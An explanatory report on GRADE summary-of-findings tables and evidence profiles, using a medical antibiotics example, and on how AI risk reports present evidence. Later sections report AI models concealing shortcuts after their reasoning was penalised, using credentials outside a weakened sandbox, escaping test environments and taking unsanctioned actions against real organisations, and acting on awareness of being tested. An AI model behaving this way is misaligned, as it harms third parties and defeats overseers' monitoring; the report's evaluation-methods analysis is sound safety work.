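# Summary-of-Findings Tables and Evidence Profiles for AI Risk Reports

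## What the two tables contain and how to read them

A summary-of-findings table is a short table of a medical review's main results. Each row covers one outcome, such as pain or death, and gives the size of the treatment's effect on that outcome, the amount of evidence behind the figure and a rating of how far readers can trust it. An evidence profile is a longer table that has the same rows and also records the separate judgements behind each rating. Both tables are part of GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating the certainty of evidence. More than 120 organisations in over 20 countries use or endorse GRADE, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. Medical researchers designed the tables for questions about treatments, but writers on AI risk could use them for questions with the same structure, such as how many more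 people complete a dangerous laboratory task with a chatbot than with the internet alone.

The tables condense a systematic review, in which reviewers set a question in advance, search for every study that bears on it and assess the methods of each study they include. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers pool the results statistically, in a meta-analysis, to get one estimate per outcome. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) builds the question from four parts: a population, an intervention, a comparison or "comparator" (such as a placebo) and an outcome.

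Such reviews are long. *Facilitating evidence uptake*, a project to design review summaries for public health officials in German-speaking countries, started from a rule of thumb that allows one page for key messages, three for an executive summary and 25 for the full report. The systematic reviews of health care published by Cochrane, an international organisation, often run well past 25 pages. A doctor or official with a decision to make needs a handful of numbers from a review and needs to know which of them are unreliable.

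### What GRADE rates

GRADE applies to a body of evidence, meaning all the studies that report on one outcome. It rates what older papers call the "quality" of that evidence and newer ones call its "certainty". The GRADE Working Group defines this as the certainty that the true effect "lies on one side of a particular threshold, or in a particular range". The threshold may be no effect or the smallest effect that patients would care about. A "high" rating therefore doesn't mean that a treatment works well, since raters can have high certainty that a drug does next to nothing.

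There are four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Non-randomised studies, which compare people who happened to get the treatment with people who did not, start at low. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, give the reason: the two groups may differ in ways that affect the outcome, and statistical adjustment can leave part of that difference in place. From the starting level, raters move down one step for a serious problem and two for a very serious one. Five kinds of problem count:

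- Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies, such as assessors who knew which patients had the treatment.
- Inconsistency: results that differ from study to study without a credible explanation.
- Indirectness: a mismatch between the people, treatment, comparator or outcome in the studies and those in the question.
- Imprecision: too few participants or events, which leaves a confidence interval (the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) too wide to settle the matter.
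- Publication bias: signs that studies with unwelcome results never reached print.

Raters can also upgrade non-randomised evidence when the effect is large, when larger doses produce larger effects, or when the remaining biases would have shrunk the effect rather than created it.

Evidence from studies with no comparison group is usually rated very low certainty, because these studies can't show what would have happened without the treatment. *Core GRADE 4* makes an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. One study followed more than 97,000 people after an outpatient colonoscopy and found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000 within 30 days. Either problem rarely occurs spontaneously in a given month, so the rate without a colonoscopy would be close to zero and the lack of a control group adds little bias. *Core GRADE 4* considers the estimates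 for these two harms as free of bias as those of a rigorous randomised trial.

### A summary-of-findings table, column by column

*GRADE guidelines* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) presents both tables for one question, whether antibiotics help children with acute otitis media, an infection of the middle ear. A header above the rows lists the population (children with the infection), the setting (high- and middle-income countries), the intervention (antibiotics) and the comparison (placebo). The summary-of-findings table has five rows.

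| Outcome | Risk with placebo | Risk with antibiotics (95% confidence interval) | Relative effect: risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Participants (studies) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain at 24 hours | 367 per 1,000 | 330 per 1,000 (286 to 382) | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) | 1,229 (5) | High |
| Pain at 2 to 7 days | 257 per 1,000 | 185 per 1,000 (159 to 213) | 0.72 (0.62 to 0.83) | 2,791 (10) | High |
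| Hearing at 1 month, inferred from abnormal tympanometry | 350 per 1,000 | 311 per 1,000 (262 to 375) | 0.89 (0.75 to 1.07) | 927 (4) | Moderate |
| Hearing at 3 months, inferred from abnormal tympanometry | 234 per 1,000 | 227 per 1,000 (178 to 290) | 0.97 (0.76 to 1.24) | 808 (3) | Moderate |
| Vomiting, diarrhoea or rash | 113 per 1,000 | 156 per 1,000 (123 to 199) | 1.38 (1.09 to 1.76) | 1,401 (5) | Moderate |

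The outcome column lists what the researchers counted and, where it matters, when. The two hearing rows are carefully labelled to show that their figures come from tympanometry, a test of how the eardrum moves, rather than from hearing tests. The raters took both rows down a level for indirectness.

The bottom row, on side effects, is the best one to follow across. Its second column gives the baseline risk of vomiting, diarrhoea or a rash, which is 113 per 1,000 children on placebo. A note on the column heading gives the source of that number, the median of the placebo groups across the trials. With antibiotics the risk is 156 per 1,000, with a confidence interval of 123 to 199. In this layout, the reader has to subtract one risk from the other to get the absolute effect, 43 more children per 1,000.

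The relative effect comes next. A risk ratio of 1.38 means that the side effects are 38% more frequent with antibiotics than without. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 is good news only if the event is a bad one. Tables give both relative and absolute effects because a ratio alone can mislead. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a halved risk may be a fall from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%. The figure in the intervention column is normally the baseline risk multiplied by the risk ratio (113 × 1.38 is 156), so readers can check a row with a calculator.

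The participants column lists 1,401 children in five trials. These numbers change from row to row because the trials measured different outcomes. Ten trials reported on pain at 2 to 7 days, but only three reported on the eardrum at three months. The certainty rating comes next. The original prints it as a word and a row of four symbols, with a letter that refers to a note explaining the rating.

The 2011 table ends with a column for comments. Newer tables often use that space for a plain-language sentence that gives the result and its certainty. *Core GRADE 2* recommends "likely" for moderate certainty and "may" for low. The side-effects row has moderate certainty, so its sentence would say that antibiotics likely increase vomiting, diarrhoea or rash. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter in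 Cochrane's handbook for review authors, has a worked example about probiotics for children on antibiotics. It says that probiotics probably decrease the incidence of diarrhoea in children under five and may decrease it in older children, for whom the certainty is low.

Reading down the antibiotics table, instead of across a single row, lets a parent or doctor compare the benefits and harms of treatment. Out of 1,000 children given antibiotics, about 72 fewer are in pain between the second and seventh day and about 43 more have side effects, while the trials show no clear difference in the eardrum test. The table can't show whether treatment is worthwhile, because that depends on how a parent or doctor weighs a few days of earache against a bout of diarrhoea.

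### The same row as an evidence profile

The side-effects row has about twice as many cells in the evidence profile as in the summary-of-findings table. The table below shows that row as a column, next to one for pain at 2 to 7 days, where the raters found no problems.

| Column of the profile | Vomiting, diarrhoea or rash | Pain at 2 to 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Studies (design) | 5 (randomised trials) | 10 (randomised trials) |
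| Risk of bias | No serious limitations | No serious limitations |
| Inconsistency | Serious, in absolute effects | Not serious |
| Indirectness | Not serious | Not serious |
| Imprecision | Not serious | Not serious |
| Publication bias | Undetected | Undetected |
| Events with placebo | 83 of 711 | 303 of 1,366 |
| Events with antibiotics | 110 of 690 | 228 of 1,425 |
| Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | 1.38 (1.09 to 1.76) | 0.72 (0.62 to 0.83) |
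| Baseline risk | 113 per 1,000 | 257 per 1,000 |
| Risk difference (95% confidence interval) | 43 more per 1,000 (10 to 86) | 72 fewer per 1,000 (44 to 98) |
| Certainty | Moderate | High |

The profile adds the study design, a judgement on each of the five reasons for rating down, the raw counts, and the difference between the two groups' risks. On placebo, 303 of 1,366 children were still in pain, or 222 per 1,000, yet both tables give the baseline risk as 257 per 1,000. The figures differ because the baseline is the risk in the median trial rather than the risk across all the children combined. A reader of the shorter table could learn this only from the note.

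The "serious" rating in the inconsistency cell was a close call. The trials agreed fairly well on the ratio, which is what raters normally look at, but the frequency of side effects ranged from 1% in one trial to 56% in another. Antibiotics also differ in how often they upset the stomach. And most of the events behind the increase came from a single trial, the one with the highest risk of bias. The raters decided that these problems together justified lowering the certainty by one level. Under GRADE, raters name the one category most responsible, so they named inconsistency and put the other considerations in a note. Someone who thinks the weak trial justifies lowering the certainty by another level would rate the row low, and can see from the profile which judgment they disagree with. Guyatt and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree over such calls and say that GRADE will not end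 disagreement.

The evidence profile is for people who check the work, including the review's own authors, guideline panels, and anyone who doubts a rating. The summary-of-findings table is for everyone else who has a decision to make. One table could hardly serve both groups, since the profile's five extra columns of judgements would make it harder for most readers to find the numbers they want, but without those columns sceptics would have little to inspect. The shorter table can still give more detail in places. For pain at 24 hours, the 2011 profile gives the absolute difference only as "not significant", whereas the summary-of-findings table gives the range from 286 to 382 per 1,000, which is far more useful.

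In practice, review authors complete the evidence profile first. Schünemann and colleagues advise doing this in GRADEpro, the GRADE Working Group's software, which then converts the profile into a summary-of-findings table. Cochrane reviews rarely publish the profile.

### The rules of the form

Several rules limit the authors' freedom to choose what to show once they know the results. They pick the outcomes while writing the protocol, the plan for the review, based on how important each outcome is to the people who will decide, whether or not anyone has data. An outcome keeps its row even if the row turns out empty. Cochrane's handbook illustrates this with a table on compression stockings for long flights. Three of its seven rows cover blood clots with symptoms, clots that reach the lungs, and death. Each reports nine studies, 2,821 passengers and no events, so the effect is "not estimable".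 If the authors had listed only outcomes with a result, the table would have left out the three that travellers fear most, and readers would not have learned that the trials cannot show whether stockings prevent them. Authors should still add a serious harm if it is discovered only after the protocol is written.

Cochrane allows seven rows at most. Less important outcomes stay in the body of the review, and minor side effects can share a row, as vomiting, diarrhoea and rash do above.

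Harms go in the same table as benefits. These rows are often the hardest to fill, because randomised trials tend to report common, mild side effects and miss rare ones such as suicide attempts. Schünemann and colleagues encourage authors to include non-randomised studies for such outcomes, and then to consider whether the participants differ enough from those in the trials to justify rating the row down for indirectness. Trials can also leave harms out of their reports. Only 11 of the 16 probiotics trials reported on adverse events. The reviewers took this as a sign of selective reporting and rated the row down for it.

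Each outcome gets its own rating, rather than each study getting one as a whole. Suppose the doctors in a set of trials know which patients are on the drug, and the trials record both strokes and deaths. That knowledge can influence a diagnosis of stroke but can hardly affect a count of deaths. Guyatt and colleagues use this case to show how the same trials can give weaker evidence on one outcome than on another, a difference that a single grade per study would hide.

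Finally, a reader should be able to understand the table without the text around it. Cochrane prints its tables before the background section of a review, so many readers see them first. The header therefore states the population and the comparison, the cells include units and follow-up times, and the notes give the source of each baseline risk and the reason for each lowered rating. Each major comparison needs its own table, but groups that differ only in baseline risk can share one, with a row for each group. In the stockings table, the risk ratio for clots without symptoms is 0.10 for all passengers, so the risk falls from 10 to 1 per 1,000 for low-risk passengers and from 20 to 2 per 1,000 for high-risk passengers.

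### Origins and current guidance

The GRADE Working Group began in 2000 as an informal collaboration of people unhappy with the many grading systems then in use in health care. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) explains that those systems failed, among other faults, to separate the quality of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation. Under GRADE, systematic reviewers only rate the evidence and put it in a table, and guideline panels then make the recommendation. The group published an early account in the *BMJ* in 2004. The 2011 article on antibiotics opened a long series of detailed guidance, and it presented the finished tables before explaining the steps that lead to them. Its authors had chosen the layout after pilot tests and user tests, which they called limited. The format has since spread beyond reviews of treatments. *How to present an informative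 summary of findings table for systematic reviews* (Hilgart, Miles and Chase, 2024) mentions its use for diagnostic tests, qualitative research and analyses that compare many treatments at once.

After two decades, the GRADE guidance was scattered across a great many articles. *Core GRADE*, a seven-part series published in the *BMJ* in spring 2025, is the current short statement of the method. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025) justifies the series by the need for a concise, well organised account of the essentials. In *Core GRADE 6*, the part on tables, Guyatt, Yao and colleagues (2025) ask for relative and absolute effects, a certainty rating and a plain-language summary for each outcome that matters to patients, with separate rows for groups whose baseline risks are far apart. The article's summary points, which HIFA (2025), a health information network, reprinted, add that tables should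 give the reasons for rating certainty up or down and have separate rows for subgroups where there is credible evidence that the treatment works differently.

The newer guidance is stricter about what a rating refers to, and under its rules one rating in the antibiotics table looks doubtful. For pain at 24 hours, the confidence interval runs from 81 fewer children in pain per 1,000 to 15 more. If the claim is that antibiotics reduce pain on the first day, the interval includes no effect, and *Core GRADE 2* would have raters lower the rating by at least one level for imprecision. The "high" rating could still fit a different claim. If parents cared only about differences of 100 or more children per 1,000, every effect in the interval would be smaller than that, and the raters could be highly certain that antibiotics make little difference on the first day. The 2011 table does not specify which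 claim its rating supports.

A table can use this layout without meeting the requirements for GRADE. The GRADE Working Group's requirements, updated in May 2023, set four conditions for anyone who claims to have used GRADE to assess evidence, and three more for those who make recommendations. To assess evidence with GRADE, raters must (1) define certainty as the group does, (2) explicitly consider every GRADE reason for rating it down or up, and (3) rate it in the group's categories for each important outcome, desirable or undesirable. They should also (4) present the results in an evidence profile or summary-of-findings table based on a systematic review. At the least, they must describe clearly what evidence they assessed and how they found and appraised it. The group discourages "modified GRADE" versions, arguing that many variants would bring back the confusion it set out to end.

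The tables also cover only questions that compare alternatives. Guyatt and colleagues state that GRADE's developers made it for choices between interventions or policies, not for questions about risk or prognosis. A table can include evidence on how often something happens as a baseline risk, but it can't include a row that only estimates an event's probability, with no alternative for comparison.

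## How AI risk reports set out their evidence today

AI risk reports already contain much of what a GRADE row needs, such as an outcome, a comparator and sometimes the number of participants. In the main reports of 2026, though, these items are often on different pages. The reports express confidence in ordinary words, often some distance from the finding it applies to.

### The International AI Safety Report

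*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence published before December 2025 on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. World leaders mandated the series at a summit in 2023, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on this second edition. The report makes no policy recommendations and covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, to complement broader assessments such as those of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

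Each risk section opens with a box of key information, followed by the evidence, updates since the last edition, evidence gaps, mitigations and challenges for policymakers. A reader may therefore have to read a page or more past a result to learn how far to trust it.

The section on biological and chemical weapons is a good test because its question has the right structure for GRADE. Researchers in this area run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with an AI system and with a baseline such as internet access alone. Laws and treaties make it risky to study real weapons work, so participants usually do harmless tasks that resemble it.

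Bengio and colleagues describe the effect size in this section with an adjective. They report that in one recent study AI systems without safeguards gave "substantial assistance" compared with the internet alone, and that earlier studies found no effect or a small one, generally not statistically significant. They give no scores or numbers of participants for either. Readers can tell how many studies there were only by counting the references, one for the recent study and two for the earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues also don't name who ran the recent study, but its reference number is the one used elsewhere in the section for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The positive result therefore comes from a developer, which anyone judging the risk of bias would want to know without having to match reference numbers.

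Bengio and colleagues indicate their confidence in the evidence in several places. They describe the evidence of uplift as mixed in a subheading, mention "substantial uncertainty" in the opening box, and call in the updates for larger studies to confirm the results. They give three reasons for doubting the earlier studies: the samples were small, the participants may not have been representative, and newer AI models have overtaken the ones tested. A GRADE rater would classify the first as imprecision and the other two as indirectness. But they give no matching list for the newer study, so it is hard to tell whether its results supersede the earlier ones or simply conflict with them.

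The most precise figure in the opening box is that one model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Someone who reads only the box will remember this figure, but it measures the model working alone and is only indirect evidence of how much a person would gain from using it.

The section on manipulation is much closer to a summary-of-findings table. It lists seven experiments on whether AI-generated content changes what people believe or do, and gives their effects in percentage points.

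| Topic | Participants | Exposure | Effect of AI | Effect of human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage (causing errors) | 108 | 30 minutes | +40 (error rate) | None measured |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | 2,190 | 3 turns of conversation | −16.5 | None measured |
| Political propaganda | 8,221 | Fixed text | +21.2 | +23 |
| Policy issues | 25,982 | Fixed text | +9 | +8 |
| Policy issues | 76,977 | 2 or more turns | +12 | None measured |
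| Writing with AI suggestions | 1,506 | 5 minutes | +13 | None measured |
| Trivia questions | 1,242 | 2 or more turns | +17 | +9 |

The table quickly shows that, where researchers measured both, AI did about as well as people on propaganda and policy and clearly better on trivia. But each row covers a single experiment, whereas a GRADE row covers every study of an outcome, and Bengio and colleagues describe the seven experiments as a representative sample of a larger literature. The table gives no confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell whether 9 points against 8 is a real difference. The largest effect comes from the smallest experiment, and readers cannot see how much less precise it is than the result from the experiment with 76,977 people. A final column, left out above, notes strengths and weaknesses, such as simple questions or the use of financial incentives, but includes no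 judgement on whether they should lower confidence in the results.

In the section on cyberattacks, a third format gives something like a certainty rating but no estimate of effect. A table lists types of attack, the trend in each, and a verdict on whether AI contributed. The verdict is "very likely" for phishing and deepfakes and "likely" for influence operations. For the theft of data and credentials, AI's part seems limited and probably secondary to other causes. The verdicts on phishing and influence operations come with short reasons, much like explanatory notes. The numbers in the table can mislead. For example, the 32% rise in identity-based attacks in the first half of 2025 is the rise from all causes. No column estimates how many of those attacks would have happened without AI, as a comparator would.

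### A developer's report on its own models

AI companies also publish assessments of their own systems. In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, Anthropic considers whether its models might act against the intentions of their developers or users and cause a catastrophe. It argues from eight numbered claims to an overall assessment of risk, without comparing two groups or counting events. The first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern how much harm known misalignment would do, how likely it is that severe misalignment has gone unnoticed, and whether safeguards would limit the damage.

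Most of the claims have a grade in words, and the third claim shows how these grades combine. Anthropic claims that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each make it "unlikely", while experience with adversarially designed training and a look at how these particular models were trained each make it "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is stronger than any of the four grades supporting it. This can be sound, because several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent, but these may not be. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may notice they are being tested more often than it believes. If they do, the alignment assessment and past assessments of earlier models could be wrong for the same reason.

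Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives its overall assessment on page 71, after the limitations, and a review of it by Claude, the company's own model, on the next page. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, gives the report's length as 186 pages and notes that the misalignment rating has risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous edition. Readers have to go back through the claims to learn which part of the argument weakened.

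"Low" is also ambiguous because there is no separate rating for certainty. It could mean that strong evidence shows the risk is small, or that the risk only looks small based on weak evidence.

### What an outside reader could not check

Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which includes material left out of the public version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk.

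The difference in reasons matters when judging the next model. If the risk is low because models can't yet do great harm, it will rise as they become more capable, whereas good alignment might keep it low. A table with a single column for the rating would show Anthropic and METR in agreement. Readers would need something like an evidence profile, with a separate judgement on each part of the argument, to see that METR relied on limited capabilities and had much less confidence in the rest.

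METR's opinion was shaped partly by examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. By their account, someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring and could not have discovered the error. Medical reviewers face a similar problem when they suspect publication bias, because the results they can't see probably point in one direction. In this case, outsiders had seen the withheld examples and could report which way they pointed, but everyone else has to trust what they report.

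METR's review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more evidence. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data as well as the private report. The section covers the risks of AI systems taking over AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a companion assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most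 informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. In the spring, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a "very low" risk rating on the same topic.

METR begins these documents with a statement about redactions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that, except where the text notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions. The statement partly serves as an explanatory note, because readers learn whether the missing evidence could affect a conclusion, though not what that evidence was.

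### The nearest relatives of a GRADE table

Three reviews from 2026 use more of the methods of medical reviews, but none puts an effect and a GRADE rating in the same row.

The simplest is a narrative review of biology uplift from the middle of the year, whose search was broad but not systematic. It covers 20 papers, including 11 uplift trials. The main table sorts the trials by the participants' experience and by whether they worked in a laboratory or at a computer. Each entry gives the trial's name, the task and a symbol for the direction of the result, with an asterisk if the result was statistically significant. This layout makes gaps easy to see, such as the lack of any laboratory trial with experts. But the table leaves out effect sizes, participant numbers, baseline results, confidence intervals and certainty ratings, though several of these figures are in the text.

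The table also uses different symbols for similar results. One laboratory trial with ten participants found a gain that was not statistically significant, and the table marks it with an upward arrow. In another trial, people with AI did slightly worse than those without. That difference was not significant either, but the table marks it with a dash, so readers can't tell that the result was a loss. An estimate and an interval in each cell would have shown the direction and uncertainty of both results.

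Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, searched the literature far more thoroughly and drew on 373 primary studies of how researchers test language models and their safety. They label their confidence in each study as high, moderate or low. Studies that are peer-reviewed or reported in detail generally get a "high", while preprints and studies of few models tend to get a "moderate". They describe these labels as "comparative aids rather than formal certainty grades", and they calculate no pooled effects because the studies measured such different things. Unlike GRADE ratings, the labels apply to whole studies, which they recognise as a drawback. They handle disagreements claim by claim because, for example, a study may have strong evidence that an intervention works but weak evidence that it works on other models. For attacks on a model's safeguards, they record the number of attempts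 allowed and who or what judged success, where the studies report these details. Notes to a table would need the same information.

The closest existing example of a summary-of-findings table comes from a review unrelated to safety. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of AI routing. Routing methods decide which part of a model, which model or which AI agent should handle an input, often to save computing power. The review adapted GRADE's five reasons for rating down certainty and presented its results in a table with columns for the finding, the number of reports, the concerns and the certainty. Of its eight findings, one has moderate certainty, three have low certainty and four have very low certainty. The moderate-certainty finding is descriptive and states that most routers make a definite choice instead of blending several options.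 Every comparison of performance was rated low or very low.

The column of concerns is the best part, because a reader can trace it back to the evidence. One finding is that families of methods that often report better quality tend to report computing savings less often. The correlation across 20 families was −0.54, but it weakened to −0.13, which could easily be chance, when Mai and colleagues kept only reports from named journals and conferences. They give this inconsistency, along with risk of bias and selective reporting, as reasons for a rating of very low.

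The table has no column for the effect. For routers inside a model, it lists a low-certainty finding that methods which blend several components report gains in quality more often than methods which pick a few. The results section gives the size of this difference for one group of blending methods, an odds ratio of 2.9 with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 5.5. This ratio compares how often papers reported an improvement and doesn't measure how large the improvements were. Mai and colleagues could not pool the sizes of the improvements because the studies used too many different benchmarks, measures and baselines.

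Mai and colleagues also give two starting points for their certainty ratings. Their methods section starts comparisons of performance at low because the studies chose their own baselines, but according to the table's caption, ratings start at high and drop one level for each serious concern. The ratings fit the caption. The finding on blending is rated low and has two main concerns, risk of bias and indirectness, which would take it down two levels from high. If it had started at low, either concern should have lowered it to very low. The text and table also give different certainty ratings, moderate in one and low in the other, for the finding on how often routers fail in particular ways. Readers can catch these inconsistencies only because the concerns are written down.

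Some cells would have stayed empty even with a better layout. Raters judge imprecision mainly from the confidence interval, and for much of this literature nobody has calculated one. Only 25% of the routing studies that made an empirical comparison reported repeated runs or intervals for their main results. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

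## Deciding which AI risk claims can be a row

A claim fits a standard row of a summary-of-findings table if a writer can turn it into the question "Among these people or systems, how much does this intervention change this outcome, compared with that alternative?" This question has GRADE's four parts, with AI systems allowed in place of patients. It must also be possible for more or better studies to change the estimate. Most cells, such as the confidence interval and the certainty rating, describe how far readers can trust an estimate, so they are useless when there is nothing to estimate.

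The table below applies the test to six kinds of claim common in AI risk reports. A sandbox is a closed environment where developers run a model so that it can't affect anything outside.

| Claim | Who or what | Intervention | Comparator | Measurable outcome | Could more studies change the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot helps novices complete a laboratory task | Novices | Chatbot | Internet alone | Task completed | Yes |
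| Penalising a model's written reasoning makes it hide shortcuts | AI models in training | Penalty | No penalty | Shortcuts left unmentioned | Yes |
| The model left its sandbox in 3% of test scenarios | One AI model | None | None | Leaving the sandbox | Yes |
| A model has broken into a real company's systems | One AI model | None | None | Break-in | No, after one confirmed case |
| AI will outperform most professionals by 2050 | The world | None | None | Only in future | No, only events can settle it |
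| The overall risk from this model is low | Anyone it might affect | Often unstated | Often unstated | No single outcome | Only by changing one of the steps |

Only the claims about novices and penalties can be rows as written. The other claims may still be true and important. For example, a confirmed break-in is better established than most effects in medicine, but presenting it as a row would add no information.

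### Effects on people

Claims about uplift and persuasion easily pass the test if they have a real comparator. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account of an exercise that only appears to have a comparator. Teams worked with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Afterwards, 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.

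The exercise had people, an intervention and an outcome, but its comparator was each participant's guess about how the work would have gone without the model. To fill a row, Anthropic would have to randomly assign some participants to work without the model and count how many finished in 16 hours. If 3 out of 8 did, the task would not be impossible without the model, even if the other participants believed it was.

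Graders also estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Both figures are guesses about unaided work. They describe different submissions, so the estimate could have risen because the later teams attempted more.

### Changes to a model

Developers often run experiments in which AI models take the place of patients. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before answering. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

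The claim that penalizing a model's written reasoning increases unmentioned shortcuts can be a row. The population is AI models in training, the intervention is the penalty, and the comparator is training without it. The risk ratio for unmentioned shortcuts is 3.25, and the absolute effect is 252 more per 1,000. The table also needs a row for openly discussed shortcuts, but that row alone would make the penalty look like a success.

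The outcome cell needs more care than it would in a medical table, because it has to include the denominator of any percentage. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and leaves 10 of them unmentioned. If a penalty then cuts the openly discussed ones from 90 to 30, the unmentioned share rises from 10% to 25%, although the model still conceals only 10. Counting unmentioned shortcuts per 1,000 tasks avoids this problem.

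The cell for the number of participants should give the number of trained models as well as the number of tasks. Thousands of tasks can show precisely how one trained model behaves, but they can't show how a second training run with the same penalty would turn out, just as a thousand blood tests on one patient can't show how a drug affects other people. Developers do have an advantage over doctors, because they can copy a model and change one thing about its training. This makes the two groups more alike than random assignment could make two groups of patients.

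### Rates without a comparator

Many figures in developers' reports are rates of how often a model did something in a test. In a test where Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

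Making the older model the comparator and reporting 359 fewer escapes per 1,000 scenarios is reasonable if the question is which of the two models a company should run. The comparison can't explain the difference, because the models differ in many ways, including how often they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a separate set of audits in which Anthropic looked for signs, inside the model, that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices. Anthropic found clear signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

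cheema's complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. In GRADE's terms, the company reported a rate where readers needed an effect. Researchers could supply one by running the same scenarios with and without the cues that give the test away. That claim would pass the test for a row, with the cues as the intervention.

A rate can have its own table layout when a comparison is impossible or unnecessary. *GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues) lists studies of prognosis, meaning how often something happens to people with a given condition, among the kinds of evidence that raters now assess with GRADE. A prognosis table gives the number of events, the number of people, the rate with its confidence interval and a certainty rating. It has no columns for a comparator or a risk ratio.

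For an AI model, this layout needs a column for the test conditions. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%, but this covers only chance variation between runs of this test. The institute had deliberately switched internet access on, and the safeguards against cyberattacks that protect Anthropic's general-release models were off. The conditions column should record both settings, because applying the 21% to ordinary users of Anthropic's products would be badly wrong.

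### Claims that one case can settle

The same nine runs support a different claim, that an AI model has taken unsanctioned actions against real people during a test. One run would have been enough. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes another example, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This shows that models can break out of such an environment, and that would remain true even if the next hundred models failed to. There is no reason to pool the cases, because neither claim is about an average.

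A table of cases should help readers judge whether each case is sound. Useful columns are the date, the model, what it did, the conditions, and who confirmed the account. The description of each case also has to match the claim it is meant to support. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In all four, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet. The incidents therefore prove that Claude models have broken into real systems, but they don't by themselves support the more alarming claim that a model did so knowingly.

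To find out what the models took themselves to be doing, researchers have to read the transcripts, and the result is a finding in words. GRADE has a sister method for such findings, called GRADE-CERQual, which medical reviewers use for interviews and observations. Its tables put a sentence where the effect would be, followed by a rating of confidence from high to very low, an explanation and a list of the studies that contributed. The rating depends on four things:

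- Methodological limitations: flaws in how researchers collected or interpreted the material.
- Coherence: how well the finding fits the underlying data.
- Adequacy: whether there is enough material, in enough detail.
- Relevance: whether the setting matches the one in the question.

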